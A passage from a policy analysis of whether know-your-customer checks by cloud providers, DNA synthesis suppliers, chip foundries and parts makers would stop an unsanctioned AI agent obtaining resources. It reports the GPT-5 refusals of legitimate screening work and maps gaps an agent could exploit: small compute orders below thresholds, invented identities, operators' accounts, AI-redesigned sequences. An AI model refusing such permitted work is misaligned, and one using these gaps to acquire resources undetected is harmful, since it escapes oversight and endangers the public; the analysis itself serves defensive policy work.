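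The House of Representatives passed a bill that would address this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled technology and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two senators had introduced their own version the previous month. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, supports the bill in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still pending in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

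The bureau then issued a rule without waiting for Congress. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or have a parent company based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres already serving such companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

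This gives data centre operators a strong reason to find out who owns their biggest customers, but much less reason to investigate small ones. The rule applies above 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. An agent renting eight would reach about 1% of that. The rule also applies only if the customer of record belongs to one of the listed countries.

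### Other countries

China has a much broader identity requirement than the United States. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud companies to obtain customers' real identities, whatever the size of the order, and forbids them to serve anyone who won't provide this information. Nearly every adult in China carries a national identity card, which makes such a check cheaper than it would be for an American company with customers all over the world.

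The European Union and Britain have mostly regulated cloud companies' security, not how they check their customers' identities. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, makes cloud providers manage security risks and report serious incidents. It requires verified registration data for internet domain names but not for rented servers. Britain's 2018 network security regulations also cover cloud providers' own security. An agent with a stolen or invented identity could therefore face a legally required check in China that it wouldn't face in Britain or France.

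### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed a narrower scheme, in which the American government would require thorough KYC checks only for customers who use enough computing power to train one of the most capable AI models. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that level in 2023.

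Egan and Heim based the threshold on computing power because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because cloud companies already measure it. A provider bills by the hour for each chip, so it can multiply the hours by the chip's speed to estimate how many calculations a customer has done, without reading the customer's data. They suggested warning customers who reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the full threshold without passing the check would lose access.

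They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a leading AI developer or about as much. The large customers could also handle the paperwork, which would include proof of incorporation, the names of their directors, government identity numbers for their beneficial owners and a general account of what they wanted the chips for. The provider would check these details against official registers and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

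Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers from American clouds. A ban might drive those customers to build or rent elsewhere, where the American government would see less. They also valued a cloud company's power to cut a customer off at any moment, which the seller of an exported chip doesn't have.

Egan and Heim's model was banking, which has decades of experience with KYC checks, some of it discouraging. American banks had to report large transactions from 1972, but many didn't until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did attempts to avoid it, with customers splitting their money into transactions below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim feared that AI developers might split up their computing in a similar way. They wanted cloud companies to share information to spot this, although American competition law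 might hinder such sharing.

The checks can also become expensive, as they have in banking. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion to comply with financial crime rules in 2022, more than 200 times the highest cost estimate for the 2024 cloud rule. Egan and Heim argued that their scheme would cost far less because it would affect so few customers.

### An agent below the threshold

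That saving comes from leaving out small customers, and an unsanctioned agent could easily be one. In the earlier example, an agent runs a copy of itself on eight chips. If each chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, together they can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The agent would take about 40 years to trigger the first warning and about 80 to reach the threshold.

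A large population of agents would be easier to notice. A thousand copies on 8,000 chips would reach the same total in about a month if they all used one account at one cloud company. Eight thousand advanced chips are also hard to rent without talking to a salesperson. The threshold would therefore give some protection against the large-scale replication that METR worries about, but very little against the first few copies.

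Egan and Heim designed their threshold with the training of new models in mind and left the running of existing ones for later work. In a footnote, though, they imagine an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and looks for more computing power, and they say providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. Their threshold wouldn't ensure that for a small order.

They also proposed combining their scheme with the identity checks in Trump's 2021 order, so that every cloud customer would face a light check and only the largest would face a thorough one. This might hinder an agent with modest needs, which would have to get past the light check or use an account that had already passed it. The United States has not put the light check into force, and its November 2026 rule covers only customers big enough to need hundreds of chips.

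## Does DNA synthesis screening stop a buyer nobody knows?

Unlike a cloud company, a company that makes DNA to order has to read the customer's sequence to make it, so it can check the sequence as well as the customer.

*Synthetic DNA* is DNA that a machine builds from chemicals, following a sequence in a computer file. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and cancer treatments. They usually order it on a supplier's website and receive it by post. A typical gene-length piece costs $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security projects, so they have an interest in the subject seeming important, though they know it unusually well.

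### Why mail-order DNA is a chokepoint

IFP argues that almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention, including the sale of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA synthesis. A DNA sequence can show whether the buyer wants part of the smallpox virus or a protein that glows, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions.

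Long pieces of DNA are also hard to make accurately, so few companies sell them. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. About 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so three governments could regulate about 70% of them.

The market for short pieces of DNA is harder to control because it has up to five times as many manufacturers, and suppliers have less evidence of what a short piece belongs to. Some laboratories also own *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that print DNA on site, so they don't have to order all their DNA from a supplier.

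IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Many suppliers therefore see little risk in skipping screening, and those that do screen get little benefit from it themselves.

### From the web form to the reviewer

Suppose Leila, a vaccine researcher at a university, orders a gene from a supplier she hasn't used before. She opens an account, and the supplier verifies her identity and runs a basic check on her and her university. When she places the order, the supplier verifies the delivery address and the payment. Software compares her sequence with known *sequences of concern*, which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

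If nothing matches, the supplier makes the gene and ships it. If something matches, an employee finds out more about Leila and why she wants the gene, then ships the order, refuses it or asks for more documents. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* calls this last stage *follow-up screening*.

Screening flags few orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports a test of SecureDNA, a screening system, that its developers ran on real synthetic genes. More than 99% of the sequences passed, and 96% matched nothing. The developers estimated that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

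This spares most honest customers any delay and lets experts concentrate on the orders that could do the most harm. But the sequence then largely determines how much anyone finds out about the customer, so a stranger who orders harmless DNA may deal only with software.

### What a new customer has to show

By 2024 the main sets of rules for checking DNA customers had become quite similar. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares an American framework, British guidance, an industry protocol and an international standard. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also establish that the customer is a legitimate user of such material and has a legitimate use for that particular sequence.

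IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that promotes screening, has turned these rules into forms. A new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, delivery address, institution and website. The supplier compares the name with government watchlists, checks that the email address works and matches the institution, and looks up the delivery address.

When a customer orders a sequence of concern, the supplier asks harder questions. It might verify the customer's identity through a video call, a commercial identity service or a government identity document. The customer also has to explain what the DNA is for and provide evidence that they are a scientist who does this kind of work, such as publications, a grant or a licence. If the institution has a biosafety officer, the officer can sign to confirm that the institution has approved the project. If the supplier doesn't know the institution, IBBIS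 recommends verifying at least two other signs that it is genuine, for example that it legally exists and trains its staff in biosafety.

Suppliers still have to use a lot of judgement. Carter and colleagues report that customers asked to describe their work often write only "research purposes". Even a detailed answer can be hard to assess, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. A man with a doctorate in biomedical engineering said he had "new appreciation for the other side" after trying to evaluate some flagged orders at an IBBIS workshop. The rules also don't settle some basic questions, such as whether a working email address is enough identification for a new customer ordering harmless DNA.

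An unsanctioned agent with an invented identity could probably answer the basic questions. The follow-up would be much harder because the agent would need a research record that fits the sequence and an institution willing to confirm it. A stolen identity might come with a research record, but the supplier's questions could reach the real researcher or their biosafety officer.

An agent whose operator worked at a real laboratory might also order through the operator's account, as the DN42 agent did at Amazon. A DNA supplier would be more likely than Amazon to notice, because its software flags a dangerous sequence no matter who orders it. The supplier's staff may then contact someone at the laboratory who never approved the purchase.

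Suppliers could lose some of this advantage by making ordering easier for customers they trust. For example, SecureDNA's developers designed exemptions that let approved laboratories order particular hazardous sequences without being refused. They tied the exemptions to a physical security key, which should be harder for software to misuse than a password.

### How well does the software recognise danger?

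The software does well on the standard test. In August 2025 NIST, the American government's standards institute, began a monthly exercise, described in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Suppliers can download 1,000 sequences and label each "flag" or "no flag". They should flag 200 and pass another 200, and the other 600 don't count towards the score.

To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and correctly label more than 75% of the graded ones. By July 2026 the median scores were 96.75% and 97.88%. A supplier with the median catch rate would miss six or seven out of 200 dangerous sequences.

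These scores probably overstate how well the industry as a whole screens orders. Participation is voluntary, and suppliers that don't screen have no reason to take part. Participants also know they are being tested. The exercise tests only the screening software, so a supplier could get a perfect score and still ship a flagged order to anyone who asked.

AI has made dangerous sequences harder for software to detect. Screening tools traditionally look for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but AI design tools can change a protein's sequence until it looks unfamiliar while keeping its predicted shape much the same. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening tools missed many such redesigns. The team had generated more than 70,000 versions of 72 proteins of concern, working only on computers.

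The tools' developers then upgraded them. Afterwards they caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

It is unclear how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked. NIST and its partners made redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory and found that a version with the right predicted shape didn't necessarily keep its function. IFP therefore considers AI redesign a less urgent problem than suppliers that don't screen at all. But it expects AI to erode this margin of safety. Some developers are working on tools that predict what a sequence does instead of what it resembles.

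Those tools would matter most against an AI like the one Yudkowsky describes, which designs new molecules. Software that compares orders with known dangers would find no match, so the order would pass as harmless and the supplier would ask the AI only the basic questions.

### Would a supplier ship to a stranger?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered potentially dangerous sequences from 38 suppliers in a *covert test*, an authorised attempt to buy under false pretences to find out whether sellers check. Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped them.

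IFP says that people "hotly debated" the method. One difficulty with any such test is that a delivery doesn't reveal why the supplier sent the order. The supplier may not have screened it, or its software may have missed the danger. But staff may also have looked into the customer, found biosecurity researchers with a plausible reason to buy, and approved the order as the rules allow. Orders rarely failed, but the figure of 36 out of 38 doesn't show how often a complete stranger would have succeeded.

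An exercise by NIST had the same problem. In June 2025, NIST ordered pieces of viral DNA of the kind it uses to help laboratories develop diagnostic tests. The supplier flagged the order and questioned NIST about it. NIST then sent the same order to other suppliers.

In nine of the twelve orders NIST reports, the supplier followed up before providing the DNA. In the other three, the supplier asked nothing. NIST suggests that those suppliers may not have screened, may have judged the sequences safe, or may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The overall result is much better than MIT's, but NIST is a government agency that ordered under its own name.

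The IFP team's experience was closer to an unknown buyer's. In 2025 a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome to their coworking office without asking any questions. They also helped with one unpublished covert test and have seen the evidence from two others, from 2023 and 2024. They say these tests support the view that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer. The testers kept the results private to avoid exposing particular weaknesses, which is sensible but means that outsiders can't check the claim.

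Together, the tests give good reason to think that some suppliers would fill a dangerous order from a stranger, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

### Handing the checks to an AI

Suppliers have a financial reason not to look closely at who their customers are. Software can screen a sequence, but checking a customer takes skilled staff. British researchers estimated that for each flagged order, screening the sequence costs £0.53 and checking the customer costs £73. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise contrasts cheap screening tools with the highly skilled labour that human review requires.

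AI could make the customer check much cheaper. For *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 41 real life scientists from around the world and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. They asked five AI models to check whether the customer worked at the stated institution, whether it was a genuine life sciences organisation, whether the email address belonged to it, and whether the customer or the institution appeared on a sanctions list. The models also looked for earlier work that would explain the order.

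Two experts doing the same job by hand took an average of 15.6 minutes per customer, at a cost of $14.04. The best AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialist databases, took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, including the time of a person who read its report and made the decision. The model got 90.2% of the checks right, compared with 89.0% for the experts. It was also better at citing reliable sources and reporting them accurately.

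The comparison was a little unfair to the humans. Both experts were co-authors, not professional screeners, and the researchers had spent much more effort refining the AI's instructions than training the people. With only 41 customers, they also couldn't have reliably detected a gap in accuracy smaller than about 10 percentage points. But the models they tested all came out before November 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. (The researchers had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because these often refused to do the screening, citing biosecurity concerns.)

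More suppliers might screen orders if each check cost less. A $14.04 check adds between 7% and 20% to the price of a typical gene, while a $1.18 check adds less than 2%. The real saving may be smaller, because the study didn't count the cost of writing to customers for more information. *AI to screen DNA orders* (Acelas) includes a 2015 estimate that following up flagged orders with customers takes 87% of the time suppliers spend on screening.

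### What is left for the human reviewer?

About $1.08 of the $1.18 pays for the human reviewer, who spends a little over a minute on each customer, reading the AI's report and deciding whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more documents. Acelas and colleagues insist that a person should keep making this decision, because an AI's mistakes could let a dangerous order through or deny an honest scientist something they need.

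However, they measured how well the AI gathered facts, not how well the reviewer decided. A reviewer who has read hundreds of accurate reports may start approving them out of habit. A minute is also too short to repeat the AI's research, so the reviewer will catch a mistake only if something in the report looks odd.

This matters most when a customer is lying, but the 41 scientists in the main study were all real. In a small extra test, the five AI models each screened a fabricated customer twice, once with the specialist databases and once without. They noticed most of the warning signs every time, but in eight of the ten attempts they accepted a false institution as genuine. One invented customer can't establish a failure rate, and the researchers are tentatively planning a larger test. Until somebody runs one, the 90.2% is weak evidence of how AI screening would cope with an unsanctioned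 agent.

The study also left out most of the real customers who would be hardest for a supplier to distinguish from invented ones. The researchers could profile only people with publications, patents or other public records, and students, technicians and founders of new companies often have few of these. Acelas and colleagues expect suppliers to keep relying on direct contact and manual review for such customers.

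If suppliers follow that advice, automation could improve the human check, because staff would spend less time looking up well-known professors and more time talking to buyers nobody has heard of. But a supplier could also keep the savings and use its one-minute review for every buyer.

### American law

The United States has tried to improve screening mainly through the rules for its research grants. Its first guidance for suppliers, in 2010, was voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). President Biden's AI order of October 2023 led to a 2024 framework that required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened, but suppliers only had to declare that they did. IFP reports that covert tests later found that some suppliers who claimed to screen didn't do it well enough.

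In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

The new policy replaces the suppliers' declarations with outside verification. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 *nucleotides*, the units that make up DNA, with software that NIST has verified. It must also run KYC checks, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep its records for at least eight years, much longer than the 2024 proposal would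 have required of cloud companies.

NIST will also run its own covert tests. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules could lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, which would include an unsanctioned agent acting as a new customer. Suppliers that serve buyers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that they don't have to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

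*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other worries among specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but finds some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy doesn't deal with benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls compulsory screening real progress but isn't sure NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

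The government also plans to publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest researchers will need the list to know which suppliers they may use. IFP had warned against such lists five months earlier because it wants dishonest buyers to remain unsure which suppliers screen.

Congress could extend the checks to everyone. In June 2026, scientists, former White House officials and technology executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for this in a letter published by Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would make screening compulsory, but it was still a bill when the new policy came out. NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills into a single law covering every supplier and reseller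 that serves American or foreign customers.

### Other countries

In July 2026 Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA suppliers to screen their customers. The European Union may become one of the first to do so. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make suppliers assess whether each prospective customer has a legitimate need for certain biological products. The Commission compares these assessments to know-your-customer (KYC) checks in other industries. EU governments and the European Parliament could still change the proposal.

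Britain has so far relied on voluntary guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, but the government has made compulsory screening a priority. A cost-benefit analysis for Britain estimated that every £1 spent on it would produce £3.50 in benefits by preventing pandemics. New Zealand's government has introduced screening legislation.

American rules may affect suppliers elsewhere before these plans become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies will adopt screening to keep access to American customers. IFP reports that at least one German supplier has already started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

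This pressure works only on suppliers that want those customers. China has more gene-length suppliers than any other country, and the pressure may do little there if those suppliers sell mainly at home. IFP says leading Chinese suppliers have already taken significant steps to improve their security, but it doesn't mention any Chinese law that would require the rest to do the same.

### Laboratories that do the work

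An AI that had bought DNA would still need somebody to use it. In 2025 Sentinel Bio helped fund a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks doing laboratory experiments, some with help from AI models. Those with AI help weren't substantially better at the full set of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, although they did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and IFP doubts that later trials will be as reassuring.

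Yudkowsky's AI solved this problem by finding a helper who asked no questions. An agent today might try to hire a *contract research organisation*, a company that runs experiments for clients, or a *cloud laboratory*, where robots do much of the work, following instructions customers send online.

Carter and colleagues note that specialist contract research organisations take fewer orders than a typical DNA supplier and talk to customers more. While negotiating a contract, these organisations learn much of what a formal check would cover. An AI agent would have to keep up its story through weeks of technical discussion with people who understand the work. But these conversations aren't designed as security checks, and a scientist who wants the contract may care more about whether the experiment is possible than about who is paying for it.

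Less is known about what cloud laboratories check. Part of their appeal is that they can reduce contact with customers, so they may depend more on a formal identity check. The 2024 American framework listed both kinds of laboratory among the organisations that might have to screen, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* treats laboratories that don't make and distribute DNA themselves as a separate case.

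When a laboratory orders DNA for a client, the supplier often has no contact with the client and may not know that there is one. The supplier's software can still flag a dangerous sequence, but somebody at the laboratory has to find out who wants it. The rules that Carter and colleagues compared generally expect the laboratory to identify the client and the purpose of the work, but this is the least developed part of customer screening.

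## Do contract manufacturers and print-on-demand services ask what an order is for?

Contract manufacturers usually want to know whether they can make a product and whether the customer will pay, but many never need to find out what the product is for. Makers of advanced chips are the main exception, because American export rules give them strong reasons to look into their customers. Those rules became much stricter after one company made a very expensive mistake.

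Practice varies within each trade, but these are the usual checks and the people or software that carry them out:

| Supplier | Can we make it? | Will the customer pay? | Does export law restrict it? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip foundry | Engineers from both companies, over months | Finance staff, under a long contract | Compliance staff | Compliance staff, relying partly on the customer |
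| Circuit-board maker or assembler | Software, then often an engineer | A bank or card company | Often the customer, who declares it | Often nobody |
| Online parts service | Software, sometimes a machinist | A bank or card company | Often the customer, who declares it | Software or staff may look for weapons |
| Printer of books and goods | Software | A bank or card company | Seldom relevant | Software or staff may look for banned content |

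### The customer behind the customer

A *foundry* makes chips to other companies' designs. Very few foundries can make the most advanced chips, and those that can have fairly few customers for them. The foundry's engineers typically work with the customer's engineers for months before production starts, and the business relationship may last for years. A foundry should therefore be much better able than a cloud company to find out who is behind an order.

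TSMC, the leading foundry, nevertheless made a key part of the AI processors of Huawei, a Chinese technology company. The United States has strictly limited exports to Huawei since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made *wafers*, the silicon discs on which foundries print chips, for a Chinese design firm called Sophgo. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, puts their value at roughly $500 million in a letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He says Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denies this, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

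Each wafer holds many *dies*, the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, put the number at up to two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Even by the lower estimate, a very large order got past TSMC, which knew its customers well.

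TSMC learned from an outside firm that one of its dies was inside a Huawei product. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see how they were made, found the die in 2024. According to a source quoted by The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing the discovery, and TSMC then told the US government. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

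The Commerce Department began investigating TSMC. Export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so TSMC could owe more than $1 billion, according to TechSpot. In his August 2026 letter, Moolenaar still described this penalty as a possibility.

A better identity check probably wouldn't have prevented the sale, because Sophgo was a real company that designed chips. TSMC needed to know who would end up with the dies. Cloud companies had much the same problem with Funnull, the company that passed rented internet addresses to scammers.

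The case came to light because Huawei put the dies in a product that others could obtain, which let TechInsights examine them. An unsanctioned agent that ordered hardware for its own use would have no reason to sell any of it, so a firm like TechInsights might never see it.

### Guilty until measured

Before the discovery, the American government had given foundries a list of warning signs. One was a chip that had more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) and the fast memory that AI chips use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer transistors were still powerful enough to fall under the export restrictions. Customers could misstate a chip's performance, and their contracts might forbid the foundry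 from studying the design file. If another company did the *packaging*, building dies into a finished processor, the foundry might not know how powerful the result would be.

The bureau responded by issuing the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025. A foundry must presume that a logic chip, which calculates instead of storing data, is a restricted AI chip if it is made with a process from roughly the past decade. The foundry then needs an export licence unless it can use an exemption or has evidence that the chip is less powerful, and the customer's word alone is no longer enough.

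The foundry can accept a data sheet from a government-approved designer. The bureau's first list had 33 of them, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. For other customers, the foundry can estimate the number of transistors in the finished processor if it packages the processor itself outside Macau, China and other countries under an American arms embargo. One of 24 approved packaging companies can also vouch for the number.

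To make the estimate, the foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into each square millimetre. Suppose the process fits 100 million and the die measures 250 square millimetres. The die has at most 25 billion transistors, which is below the rule's basic limit of 30 billion, so the foundry doesn't need to treat it as a restricted chip. If the finished processor contains two of these dies, the total is 50 billion and the presumption stands. (The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for processors without the fast memory.)

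This estimate is hard for a customer to falsify, because the foundry knows its own process and can measure the die. It also applies whoever the customer is, so a foundry that was wrong about who was buying could still notice that the processor was too powerful to export without a licence.

The bureau was more lenient with designers based in Taiwan and many countries friendly to the United States. They can vouch for their own chips without being on the approved list if they give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes on to the government every three months. As part of this, the foundry completes a know-your-customer form with 21 questions. It must say, for example, whether the designer lacks a website, has ordered more than a company of its size should need, is paying above the market price, or has refused to say who will use the chips. If the foundry answers "yes" to a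 question and can't explain why, it must investigate before going ahead.

A company that an AI agent invented last month would probably do badly on this form, because it would have few employees, no history and a disproportionately large order. An established designer secretly ordering for someone else would do much better. Sophgo is Chinese, so it wouldn't have qualified under the rule to vouch for its own chips, but a similar company based in Taiwan might qualify.

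### Is the foundry rule still in force?

The foundry rule's legal position has been uncertain since May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. The foundry rule depended on a worldwide licence requirement in that regulation. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July letter that the administration had inadvertently removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. She feared that foundries could again make advanced chips for unvetted middlemen.

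Moolenaar was less alarmed, writing in August that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. But he wanted the bureau to confirm publicly that the rule still applied, in case a foundry decided it didn't. In discussing a decision by Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury concludes that even the AI Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect, although the government has said it won't enforce it.

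The Bureau of Industry and Security is still administering the foundry rule. In April 2026, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers more time to seek approval. From the end of December 2026, a designer that isn't on the approved list can keep vouching for its chips only if it applies for approval, and only for 180 days while it waits. With a billion dollars at stake, TSMC also has a reason to keep checking its customers, whatever happens to the rule.

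### Fifty circuit boards

The engineering firm that wanted fifty circuit boards would face far fewer questions. Software would typically price the order from the board's size, the number of copper layers and the quantity, and check for faults such as copper tracks so close that they might touch.

An engineer who reviews a board's design closely may still have little idea what the board does. A company that makes bare boards receives a pattern of copper and holes. An *assembler*, which solders on the components, also receives a parts list and can tell from it that the board has a radio or drives a motor, but the same motor controller might go into a wheelchair or a weapon.

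An end-use check is much less informative for a circuit board than for a piece of DNA. Most electronic designs are new and have many harmless uses, so there is no obvious equivalent of a list of dangerous sequences. An AI agent could truthfully say it was ordering a motor controller, and the manufacturer would learn almost nothing.

Manufacturers have to take care with military designs because export law may restrict both the boards and the drawings. They commonly ask the customer whether a design falls under these rules. A defence contractor has lawyers who can answer this, and it expects to lose its contracts if it lies. A dishonest customer can say no, and the manufacturer then has to notice something odd about the design to catch the lie.

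It is hard to say how often board makers would notice. MIT's covert test and NIST's exercise covered DNA suppliers, and their results don't apply to board making, which has different products and rules. A test of board makers would also be harder to design, because a company that ships an ordinary-looking board to a stranger hasn't necessarily missed anything. The testers would need to order a board that a careful manufacturer ought to question.

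### Price and patience

Cost would probably stop an unsanctioned agent from having an advanced chip made long before a foundry's compliance staff did. Designing a chip for one of the newest manufacturing processes can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *masks*, the stencils that carry the design, can cost millions more. Even if the whole project cost only $100 million, that money would rent the eight AI chips in the earlier example for about 475 years.

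The agent would also have to wait. Designing a chip often takes more than a year, and a foundry then takes several months to build an advanced chip in dozens of layers. If the first version has a serious fault, the customer may need new masks and another few months of production. AI could make design much faster and cheaper, because engineers do it on computers, but it wouldn't shorten the wait at the foundry much.

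On older processes, several customers can share a wafer and its masks, which can bring the price of a few prototype chips down to thousands of dollars. These chips can be useful in sensors or simple controllers, but they are far too weak to run a large AI model.

Cost is much less of a barrier to ordering circuit boards. A small batch of simple boards may cost less than $100 and arrive within a week or two. An agent that could pay $24 an hour to run itself could afford many such batches. Assembly adds to the price and may take longer, especially if a component is out of stock, but a modest project could still easily fit a hobbyist's budget.

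Price and production time therefore limit the same orders that manufacturers have most reason to check. Advanced chips are expensive and slow to make, and their manufacturers have strong legal reasons to investigate customers. Manufacturers of simple boards, which are cheap and quick to make, have few such reasons. Checks would be more useful if they were strictest for cheap products.

Cost also doesn't stop a wealthy buyer. Huawei could afford half a billion dollars' worth of wafers, so TSMC's checks on its customer were the main obstacle. An AI agent would be in a similar position if a large company or a government were paying its bills.

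### Parts made to order

Online parts services work much like board makers. A customer uploads a drawing or a 3D model, chooses a material, and gets a price. The service then prints the part, cuts it from metal or plastic, or sends the job to another workshop.

In the best-documented failure in this trade, 3D Systems, an American company that owned the parts service Quickparts, emailed customers' drawings to Quickparts' office in China for price quotes. Some of the drawings showed military electronics and spacecraft, according to *3D printer company to pay U.S. up to $27 million* (Freifeld, 2023). American law treats sending such a drawing abroad as an export, even if nobody makes the part.

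In February 2023, 3D Systems agreed to settlements of $20 million with the State Department, $2.77 million with the Commerce Department and up to $4.54 million with the Department of Justice (2023), whose case concerned work under certain NASA and Defense Department contracts. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed 19 violations, which also included exporting a metal powder to China without a licence and failing to keep proper records. The company admitted to this conduct.

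The State Department counted another 132 violations of its own rules by 3D Systems and accused the company of disregarding its responsibilities, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). It said the illegal exports continued even after the company had discovered the problem. The government had also warned the company earlier. An agent explained the rules to one of its managers, and the bureau followed up with a formal letter in April 2017, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

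The case wasn't about customers lying, so it is weak evidence about how a parts service would treat an AI agent. It does show that a service can handle many sensitive drawings without properly checking whether export law covers them. The employees had the drawings, but their job was to find out what the parts would cost.

### Would a printing service recognise a gun?

Guns are one of the few products where parts services commonly care what an order is for. Many ban orders for guns and gun parts in their terms of use. A ban gives the company grounds to cancel an order, but a person or a program still has to recognise the part. That is fairly easy for a complete pistol frame and much harder for a small spring or bracket that could belong to almost any machine. We can't tell from the bans how many such orders the companies catch.

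Lawmakers have concentrated on people who print guns themselves. By June 2026, about a third of American states had banned or regulated homemade guns without serial numbers, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). Police reported recovering nearly 27,500 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The Justice Department report with these figures doesn't include how many were made with 3D printers.

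Some proposals would move the identity check to the sale of the printer. A bill introduced in the New York Assembly in 2025 would require a criminal background check for anyone buying a 3D printer capable of making a gun. This would be a serious obstacle to an agent without a human helper, but it would also inconvenience everyone who wanted a printer for harmless uses, such as making toys.

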